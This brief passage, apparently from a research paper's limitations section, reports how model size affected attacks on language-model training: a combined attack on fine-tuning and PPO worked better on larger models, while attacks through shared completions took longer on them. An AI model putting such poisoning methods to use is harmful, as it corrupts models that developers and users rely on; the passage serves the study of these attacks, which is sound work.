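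The experiments described here give little guidance about the largest models, because they used models with at most 14 billion parameters and the effect of size was inconsistent. Larger models were more vulnerable to the combined attack on fine-tuning and PPO, but most of the attacks through shared completions took longer to work on the larger model.
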